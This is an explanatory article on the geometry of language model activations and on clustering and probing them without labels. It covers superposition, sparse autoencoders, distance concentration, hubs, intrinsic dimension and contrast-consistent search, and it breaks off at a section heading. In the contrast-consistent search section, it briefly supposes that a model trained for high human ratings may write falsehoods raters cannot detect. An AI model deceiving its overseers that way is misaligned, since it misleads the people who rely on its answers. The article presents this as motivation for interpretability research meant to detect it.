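# The geometry of language model activations and the search for clusters in them without labels

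## Activations as points and directions in a vector space

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. For every word or fragment of a word, it computes long lists of numbers, and everything that goes into the prediction passes through those lists. Just as three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, a list of three thousand numbers fixes a point in a space of three thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance and angle in it still follow the formulas taught in school. Researchers can therefore ask whether texts on the same subject land near each other, and whether the points form clusters, meaning groups of points closer to one another than to the rest. They can also ask whether an algorithm could find those clusters, and with them the concepts the model works with, without being told what to look for.

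For a long time, searches without labels gave poor results, while searches for one named concept usually did better. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and older ones such as GPT-2, because reading a model's activations requires access to its weights. Researchers mostly don't know whether the much larger commercial models have the same geometry.

### From a token to an activation

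Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network built as a stack of similar layers. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that has one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. At this stage, the vector for "France" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

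The layers then add context. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that after l layers the vector is

hₗ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₗ

where h₀ is the embedding and uᵢ is whatever layer i added. This running total is the residual stream, and the standard account of it comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An addition stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. At the end, one more matrix converts the vector for "is" into a score for every possible next token, and "Paris" should score high.

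An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers. The model has 26 layers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 2,600 activations. Activations vary in length across models, from hundreds of numbers to tens of thousands.

There is little reason to expect each of the 2,304 numbers to stand for something. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Because the individual coordinates have no special status, researchers look for directions and small subspaces instead. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to each other, found that two language models write certain features into such subspaces for later layers to read. One of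 these subspaces, in GPT-2, has three dimensions.

### Distance, angle and projection

The points p = (1, 2, 2), q = (2, 4, 4) and r = (2, 2, 1) are enough to show the basic measures.

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. From p to q it is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and from p to r it is √(1 + 0 + 1), about 1.41, so r is closer to p. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only directions. It is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For p and q it is 18 / (3 × 6) = 1, and for p and r it is 8 / (3 × 3), about 0.89, so by this measure q is closer to p. An algorithm that groups by distance would therefore put p with r, while one that groups by angle would put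 p with q. Both groupings are valid, so a claim that activations cluster is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

A subspace is a flat piece of the space through the origin, such as a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional counterpart. It contains every sum of multiples of a few chosen directions. Projecting a point onto a subspace means moving it to the nearest point in that subspace. Projecting p onto the plane of the first two coordinates gives (1, 2, 0), but so does projecting (1, 2, −5), which is 7 units from p. Every two-dimensional picture of activations is a projection like this, so two dots that touch in the picture may be far apart in the model's activation space.

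Projecting onto a single direction is even simpler. If u is a unit vector, the dot product p · u measures how far p extends along u. For u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Most of the methods below end by computing a number like this.

### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is about tennis, say, or that it is a question. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction of its own, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

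f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here x is the text, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ(x) is its strength. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. A few features would describe it (tennis, the two players, England, a decisive win), and the thousands of others would have strength zero, so the sum is sparse.

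The idea predates transformers. In early word embeddings, the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man", as though gender were a fixed displacement. The cosine similarity of the two steps measures how close to parallel they are. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, tracked this similarity through training and observed that in realistic settings it can rise and then fall, and seldom reaches 1. The lower the similarity, the worse a direction fitted in one context performs in another.

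A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one feature shifts the measured values of others, an effect called interference.

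Three features cannot all have mutually perpendicular directions in two dimensions. If their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, they are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine similarity of any two is −0.5, far from the 0 of perpendicular directions, but no other arrangement brings all three pairs closer to perpendicular. To read a feature, we project the activation onto that feature's direction and replace a negative result with zero. This replacement is called ReLU and is common in neural networks.

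| Features present | Activation | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present. When two are present, both readings drop to half their true value. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as that of a text with none of them. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

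Training has produced arrangements like this in tiny networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained such networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The paper warns that it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

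In theory, a model can represent many more features than it has dimensions, provided few are present at once. Suppose it has m features, of which at most k are present at a time. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) modeled the reading of feature i as the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all features j, where zⱼ is the value of feature j, aⱼ is the direction that represents it, and bᵢ is the direction used to read feature i. Every term with j ≠ i is interference. They proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to keep interference small for every feature, and that linear readings cannot do much better. Adding features therefore requires few extra dimensions if k stays fixed, but doubling k roughly quadruples the number required. The proof also shows that aᵢ and bᵢ need not coincide. Good readings require bᵢ to be nearly perpendicular to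 the other features' a's, but the a's themselves may be strongly correlated with one another.

### Five methods

K-means is the textbook clustering algorithm. The user picks a number k and the algorithm places k centroids, often at random data points. It assigns every activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers (or at worst leaves unchanged) the total squared distance

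Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

where c(xᵢ) is the centroid nearest to xᵢ. The result may depend on the starting positions. It will also always contain k groups, whether or not the data have any.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the points spread out most. After subtracting the mean x̄ of all the points, it finds the unit vector w that maximises

Σᵢ (w · (xᵢ − x̄))²

then the best direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. PCA has no notion of meaning. If sentence length causes more spread than truth does, length comes out first. It also returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, all at right angles, so it cannot unpack features in superposition.

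The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool designed for superposition. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation x from a dictionary of directions far more numerous than the dimensions, using only a few at a time. In the version that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give, training minimises

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in ReLU(Ex))

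summed over all activations. The matrix E computes a strength for every dictionary entry, the columns of D are the directions, and λ sets the penalty on using many of them. Counting is awkward to optimise, so in practice a smoother penalty takes its place. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty by fixing directly how many entries may be active.

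Researchers disagree about how much SAE directions reflect the model and how much they reflect the SAE's training run. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different features, and a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries should still recover a growing list of the same common features. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries, and about 70% of the features in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA. These results are decent evidence of stability, but they come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and not from the residual stream of a model that generates text.

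A linear probe needs labels. Given activations h from texts with and without some property, one fits a direction w and an offset b so that

σ(w · h + b)

comes as close as possible to 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. More flexible probes exist and do not always help. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), a comparison of probes for telling true statements from false ones, two linear methods beat a small neural network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

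Difference in means is cruder. Average the activations with the property, average those without, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced difference in means as a way to find truth directions, calling it mass-mean probing. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used the same method with 1,600 sentences per fit, classing a sentence as grammatical when w · x is positive. This rule puts the boundary through the origin, so it makes sense only if the origin lies between the two groups. Difference in means uses only the two groups' averages, so its direction can't be adjusted to avoid noise or exploit accidental regularities in the training texts, as a trained probe's can.

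Finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. The usual test is steering, which replaces h with h + αw for some strength α while the model runs, to see how the output changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which turning up an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet pushed the model's answers towards the bridge.

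### Four degrees of guidance

Searches called "unsupervised" start with very different amounts of help, and comparisons between methods go wrong when researchers don't track how much help each one had.

A purely generic search has no guidance. A researcher collects activations on a broad sample of text and runs k-means or trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. The algorithm returns the structure that is most prominent under its own criterion, and a person or another language model then has to work out what each cluster or direction means.

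Choosing the texts provides a good deal of information about what to look for, even without labels. If every text in the sample is a short factual statement and half are false, truth is one of the few things that vary. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, ran PCA only on texts that expressed the concept in question. PCA itself used no labels, but the selection of texts did. Contrast pairs provide the most information of this kind. When two texts are identical except for one property, subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they share, so searching what remains is effectively a targeted search for that property.

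Researchers can also use labels to choose features from a finished dictionary. Wu and colleagues first chose the SAE feature whose automatically written description named the concept, then instead used labelled texts to find the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Both methods chose from the same directions, so a low score for an SAE may reflect a bad description more than a bad dictionary. The results for steering are less settled. Features chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later got far better steering from SAEs on the same benchmark by using a more elaborate supervised procedure to select and label features.

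A probe or a difference in means uses labels to fit the direction itself, so it can find any direction in the space, including ones that no dictionary contains. Difference in means scored 0.942 in the same detection test. Both methods require knowing the concept in advance and having examples of it. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels, so only its accuracy on held-out texts is meaningful.

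### A family of claims

The linear representation hypothesis motivates most of these methods, but by 2026 it was unclear whether it was a single hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022, and found that the papers made different claims. In the strong form, *all* features are directions. This is false if one accepts counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. In the weak form, *some* features are directions, which is nearly impossible to refute because a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. A third, causal form concerns pairs of words that differ in one concept, and its theory covers only the last layer.

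The survey recommends limiting each claim about linearity to a named model, layer, feature and set of texts, and stating how much error the claim tolerates. A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62 to 75% accurate. Probes on the same network for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. Testing only for black and white would have suggested a failure of linearity. The survey also separates the claim that a feature can be read linearly, which is all a probe supports, from the claim that the model uses that reading to produce its output.

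*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes mathematical objects that "linear feature" can mean, including a displacement between activations, a rule for reading a value off them, one term in a sparse sum, and a whole subspace. A displacement and a reading rule are both stored as lists of d numbers, so people compare them by cosine similarity and use one in place of the other. But they transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose both equal (1, 1) and the first coordinate is stretched tenfold. The displacement becomes (10, 1), while the reading rule must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.2, even though only the coordinates have changed.

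In some parts of a transformer, a stretch of that kind leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This is true, at least in ordinary attention, of the query and key vectors that attention heads compare with each other, so a cosine similarity measured there describes one particular set of weights and not the function the model computes. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry is still a fact about the weights people actually run, but argue that anyone making a more general claim must show that it recurs across training runs.

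PCA and k-means depend on how length and angle are defined in the space, but a difference in means does not. Stretching the space along one axis stretches the difference in means in the same way. It can change which direction PCA finds to be the most spread out, because spread depends on the scale of each axis. It can also change which cluster k-means assigns a point to, because a different centroid may now be nearest.

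## Why distances mislead clustering algorithms in thousands of dimensions

In thousands of dimensions, two clusters can be well separated even though the distances between their points barely reflect it. For example, suppose two clusters lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the length of an activation in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each point is its cluster's centre plus independent normal noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, and the two centres are 10 apart. Along the line that joins the centres, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a cut halfway between them would misplace about one point in 3.5 million.

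### Concentration of distances

For two points in the same cluster, the difference in each coordinate has variance 2, because each point contributes noise with variance 1. Their squared distance therefore averages 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. For two points from different clusters, the distance of 10 between the centres adds 10² = 100, which makes the average 8,292. But the squared distance within a cluster has a standard deviation of √(8 × 4,096), about 181, so the two averages differ by little more than half a standard deviation. The typical distances, after taking square roots, are 90.5 and 91.1. If we draw one pair of each kind at random, the pair from different clusters is closer together about 35% of the time.

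The squared distance between two points is a sum of thousands of terms, and nearly all of them are noise. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives that with m independent coordinates, the typical distance between two points grows as √m while its spread stays about constant, so the spread shrinks relative to the distance as 1/√m. With normal noise, the spread is about 40% of the mean distance in three dimensions and 1.1% in 4,096. Angles also concentrate. Independent vectors with mean zero have cosine similarities of around 1/√m in size, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, so they are all nearly perpendicular.

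Real activations have correlated coordinates, so the distances between them are less uniform than they would be if the coordinates were independent. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) measured the distances between the last-layer activations of 50,000 short passages from books. In Pythia-6.9B, no two passages were closer than 15 and only two distances fell below 20, but the distances varied much more than they would between normally distributed points.

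K-means partly escapes the problem, because it compares points with centroids and not with each other. For centroids c₁ and c₂,

‖x − c₁‖² − ‖x − c₂‖² = −2x · (c₁ − c₂) + ‖c₁‖² − ‖c₂‖²

so only the position of x along the line joining the centroids matters, and the noise in the other 4,095 directions cancels. Given the right centroids, k-means would sort the example almost perfectly.

Clusters are harder to find when they contain few points. In *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) traced the failure of k-means to the pull that each point exerts on its own centroid, which is an average that includes the point. Suppose each cluster in the example has c points, all correctly placed except one. The stray point's squared distance averages about 4,096(1 − 1/c) + 100 to the centroid of its wrong cluster and 4,096(1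 + 1/c) to the centroid of the right one. The 1/c terms together favor the wrong cluster by 8,192/c, which exceeds the 100 when c is below about 80. The stray point then usually stays in the wrong cluster.

Lederman and colleagues proved that with enough noise, and with dimensions growing as the cube of the number of points, standard k-means returns nearly any balanced division of the points unchanged if it starts from that division. Hartigan's algorithm, an older variant that moves one point at a time, still recovers the clusters. It rescales each distance to cancel the effect of a point on its own cluster's center. On 200 newsgroup posts from two groups, in 5,000 dimensions, standard k-means scored 0.27 for agreement with the true groups (1 is perfect) and Hartigan's algorithm scored 0.54. Running PCA before k-means also helped considerably in simulations.

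This particular failure disappears with plenty of data. At half a million points per cluster, the self-pull in the example is worth less than 0.02 against the 100. And PCA can find the line between the centres directly. The variance along that line is 1 + 5² = 26, against 1 in every other direction. Write λ for the larger variance and γ for the number of dimensions divided by the number of points. According to the classical result, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) restates, PCA's first direction has nothing to do with the true one if λ is at most 1 + √γ. Above that threshold, the squared cosine between them approaches

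(1 − γ / (λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ / (λ − 1))

A million points give γ ≈ 0.004 and a squared cosine of 0.9998, and even a thousand points give a squared cosine of 0.85. With a million points, PCA would begin to pick up the direction even if the centres were only about half a standard deviation apart. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) derives a similar threshold without assuming that variation along the special direction is normally distributed, so the result also covers a split into two clusters.

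So concentration alone does not make clustering fail. But these formulas assume that every other direction has the same small variance, which is false for a language model's activations.

### Stronger features split the data first

PCA found the right line because the points in the example varied most along it. Suppose the activations also carry 20 other yes/no features. Each splits the points in half along its own direction, independently of the others, and has a wider gap between the halves than the feature we are looking for.

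Splitting a group in half along a gap of width g lowers the mean squared distance to the centroid by g²/4, so k-means lowers it most by splitting along the widest gap. With two centroids it splits on the strongest feature, with four on roughly the two strongest, and so on. It splits on the target feature only after dividing the data into 2²⁰ (1,048,576) cells, which is more than a million points could fill. With 1,000 clusters, each cluster corresponds to a combination of about ten strong features and contains an even mix of the two sides of the target feature.

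A method that returns directions needs 21 of them to reach the same feature, while k-means would need a million cells even if distances were perfectly reliable. *Representation Learning* (2012) argues that a clustering algorithm needs about as many parameters as the regions it distinguishes, whereas a code in which several features can be active at once may distinguish exponentially many. This is one of the better reasons to prefer sparse autoencoders to k-means, and it doesn't depend on distances being unreliable.

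The calculation is idealised, because real features are seldom independent or present in half of all texts. Many are also nested (a text about tennis is always a text about sport), so far fewer combinations occur. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, compressed embeddings of 127,600 news items into 16 learned yes/no features. Of the 65,536 possible combinations, 12,174 occurred, which is still a lot for 16 features, although 422 of them covered half the items. Part of the shortfall from 65,536 comes from the method, which pushes each item towards six active features. The study also used embeddings of whole texts, not activations from a layer.

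The identity of the current word is one of the strongest influences on the distances between activations. Ethayarajh (2019) found that in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, a word's vectors in different contexts resemble one another more than they resemble those of other words. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested this in Qwen3-8B with sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a chosen noun. Some sets used a handful of nouns and others used thousands. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's nearest neighbours came from passages ending in the same noun, until those passages ran out. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still hundreds of times what chance would give. A generic search for clusters in the middle layers is therefore likely to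 group activations by word before it finds anything subtler.

Choosing the texts carefully removes some of this competition, but it's easy to introduce more. The Banana/Shed experiment on contrast-consistent search did so deliberately with a single irrelevant word. Context also shifts the activations of weekday names, which makes the ring they form harder to find.

### A shared offset and a few enormous coordinates

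Activations contain a large component that is much the same whatever the text, so they all point partly in the same direction instead of scattering around the origin. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured the average cosine similarity between the last-token activations of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. It was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it varied little between layers.

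If each activation is a shared offset c plus an individual part e, and the individual parts are unrelated and equally long, the average cosine similarity is

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖e‖²)

On that assumption, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means that the offset is twice as long as the part of the activation that is specific to the text, and 0.2 means that it is half as long. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two Pythia activations would be no evidence that the texts have anything in common.

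Centring, which means subtracting the mean of all activations from each one, removes the similarity in angle that comes from a shared offset. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after we subtract their mean they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine similarity of −1. The Euclidean distance between them stays at 2, because subtracting the same vector from both points doesn't change their difference. So centring can greatly change a clustering based on angle, but ordinary k-means, which uses Euclidean distance, gives the same result with or without it.

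Some individual coordinates cause a similar problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel, in 2021, with first noticing that certain coordinates in GPT-2 take extremely large values. If one coordinate averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, while the other 4,095 have mean zero and variance 1, any two activations have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Centring removes the 1,000 but not the variation, which adds 2 × 100² = 20,000 to the average squared distance, more than twice the combined contribution of all the other coordinates. Normalising, which means dividing each vector by its length, does not fix this either, because that one coordinate largely determines the length. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation does work, as does dropping the extreme coordinate.

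Other extreme values affect only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes these "massive activations" as several orders of magnitude above typical values, present through many layers, and nearly independent of the content of the text. They work like a fixed bias. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces them to the weights of one layer, after which the residual stream carries them to later layers. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 in a coordinate where the others are near zero. The variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, compared with 26 along the line between the two clusters above. PCA returns the coordinate as its first direction, and k-means with two centroids puts the tokens with the large value in one cluster and all the other tokens in the second. A researcher has to remove the tokens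 with massive activations before clustering. Subtracting a mean does not solve the problem, because most tokens never had the large value.

### Hubs

Some points turn up among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others. They are hubs, and Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, a paper about evaluating generative models, explain how they arise in normally distributed data. Seen from the mean, two independent points x and y are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

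‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

A point slightly nearer to the mean is therefore slightly nearer to every other point. In the two-cluster example, a point's squared distance from its own centre has a standard deviation of about 90. For roughly one point in seven, that squared distance is at least 100 below the average, enough to cancel the 100 that separates the clusters. Such a point is at least as close to members of the other cluster as a typical member of that cluster is. Deleting the most central points only turns the next most central into hubs, and collecting more data doesn't help.

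Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, in any number of dimensions, because no point is more central than another. This is the argument for normalising vectors to unit length, but it holds only if the spread is even. Where density varies, a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side, and hubs form there. Salvy and colleagues found that projecting real embeddings onto a sphere did not eliminate the hubs.

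Nielsen and colleagues measured hubs in five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 50,000 passages of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections, and counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other points, ten times the average. The models themselves compute only one of the three comparisons they made.

When a passage is compared with the vocabulary, the "nearest" tokens are those to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. Hubs were abundant in this comparison, and every model had at least one token among its ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 of the passages. But these hubs were commas, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and", and they varied with the word frequencies of each collection. On one collection, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of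 the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not. The paper judges these hubs harmless and advises against removing them. It also proves that concentration of distances can cause them only if the model's predictions are close to uniform.

Researchers do make the other two comparisons, and in both the hubs were a nuisance. Among vocabulary entries, the hubs were mostly junk such as long runs of spaces, and one entry in OPT-6.7B was a near neighbour of 49,567 others. Among passages, the hubs were close to texts unrelated to them in meaning. The table gives the number of hubs, before and after normalising, among passages from a mixed collection of web text, code and other documents.

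| Model | Hubs by Euclidean distance | Hubs after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 156 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 201 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 180 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 34 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 41 |

Normalising the vectors removed more than half the hubs in Pythia and Llama, about a third in Mistral, and almost none in OPT and OLMo. One would expect so little change in OPT and OLMo if their last-layer vectors already had nearly equal lengths. Normalising also discards any information the lengths carried.

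A more thorough correction rescales distances locally, dividing the distance between two points by √(μ₁μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are their average distances to their own nearest neighbours. A point in a crowded region has a small μ, so the division moves it farther from points that were never meaningfully close to it. Salvy and colleagues compared several such corrections on 17 combinations of dataset and embedding, and repeating this one until the averages evened out reduced hubs the most in every case. Hubs mainly affect algorithms that build clusters by linking neighbours, since one hub can join unrelated groups, and they affect k-means less.

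### The dimension the points really fill

The surface of the Earth sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers fix a position on it. Activations with 4,096 coordinates may likewise lie near a shape with far fewer dimensions. A shape's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move while staying on it. The formation of hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, depends on this intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates. If the points around a given activation fill only ten dimensions, its nearest neighbours are informative even when the vectors have thousands of coordinates.

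Most estimates of intrinsic dimension start from nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows as rᵈ, so the ratio of a point's distance to its second neighbour, r₂, to its distance to its first, r₁, tends to get closer to 1 as d increases. The TwoNN estimator divides the number of points by the sum of log(r₂/r₁) over all of them. The estimate is about 10 if the second neighbour is typically 10% farther away than the first, and about 100 if it is typically 1% farther.

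Cai and colleagues were among those who applied estimates of intrinsic dimension to BERT and GPT-2 in 2021. Later work generally found that the estimate rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle and falls again. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues linked that peak to linguistic abstraction. It also notes that intrinsic dimension and measures of how many directions carry variance are different quantities and need not agree.

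Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise in estimated intrinsic dimension cannot be a rise in the dimension itself. A network's layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of a set. Strictly speaking, the dimension for a language model is zero, because finite texts over a finite vocabulary yield only isolated points. The estimates instead correlated with a measure of how evenly variance is spread over directions.

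However, the proof concerns dimension in the limit of vanishingly small distances, while estimators work with the distances between actual data points. A ribbon a thousandth of a unit wide looks like a line at any ordinary scale. If a layer widens it a thousandfold, its true dimension is still two, but the change matters to anyone looking for clusters. The estimates may describe something useful, but they don't measure the dimension of a manifold in the mathematical sense.

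Hubs also distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. Published estimates for Pythia's token embeddings rose from 27 for the model with 160 million parameters to 122 for the one with 12 billion. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, reproduced these figures and found that a group of unusually short vectors near the origin caused the rise. If ordinary vectors have length ρ and are nearly perpendicular, they lie about ρ√2 apart, but every short vector is only about ρ away from all of them. A token's two nearest neighbours are then both short vectors at almost the same distance, so the estimator returns a very high dimension. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors brought the estimate to between about 10 and 17 at every model size, and normalising the vectors gave similar results. Normalising failed on GLM-4.7 because 485 of its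 vectors are close to zero and share one direction, so they all end up at the same point. Quemy tested models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, far larger than those in most work in this field, but examined only their embedding tables, so the numbers don't carry over to activations in later layers.

The number of dimensions that activations appear to occupy depends on how many neighbours the estimator uses. Osman and colleagues found that nouns appear to occupy more dimensions than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but their sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions came out higher. If N points are spread evenly over n words, an estimator that uses k neighbours compares points from the same word as long as k is smaller than N/n, so it measures how that word varies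 with context. With a larger k, it includes other words and measures how words differ from each other, which gives a higher estimate. The switch came at the predicted point in all eight models they tried, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

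## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth without labels

A clustering algorithm splits activations along whatever separates them most, which is seldom the concept the researcher wants to find. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the best-known attempt to find one chosen concept, truth, without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) because human labels can be wrong. A model trained to imitate people will also imitate their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may write falsehoods that the raters can't detect. If the model nevertheless represents whether a statement is true, researchers might be able to use that representation to answer questions that no person can.

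### From questions to a probe

The researcher starts with yes/no questions and turns each into a contrast pair of texts, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other false, but the algorithm isn't given labels for which is which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation of the last token in each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

The most obvious difference between these activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations, μ⁻, from each "No" activation:

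φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

A linear probe converts each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0, while 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.49. But a probe that always returns 0.5 also has zero consistency loss, so the confidence loss penalises it. The answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

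Neither loss determines which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options on each test set and kept the better one, which uses the labels a little. They also describe a way to avoid this.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models, including T5 and GPT-J, using ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer. The averages exclude one model because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting their answers so that half were "yes", and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. CCS was almost 13 points more accurate than asking directly on T5, but 2 points less accurate on RoBERTa.

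Two other results made the method look promising. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it had learned more than a quirk of one task. And when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. A prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, though, so the prefix may have hurt the direct answers just by being unusual. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the model represented correct answers it didn't give.

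### Any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

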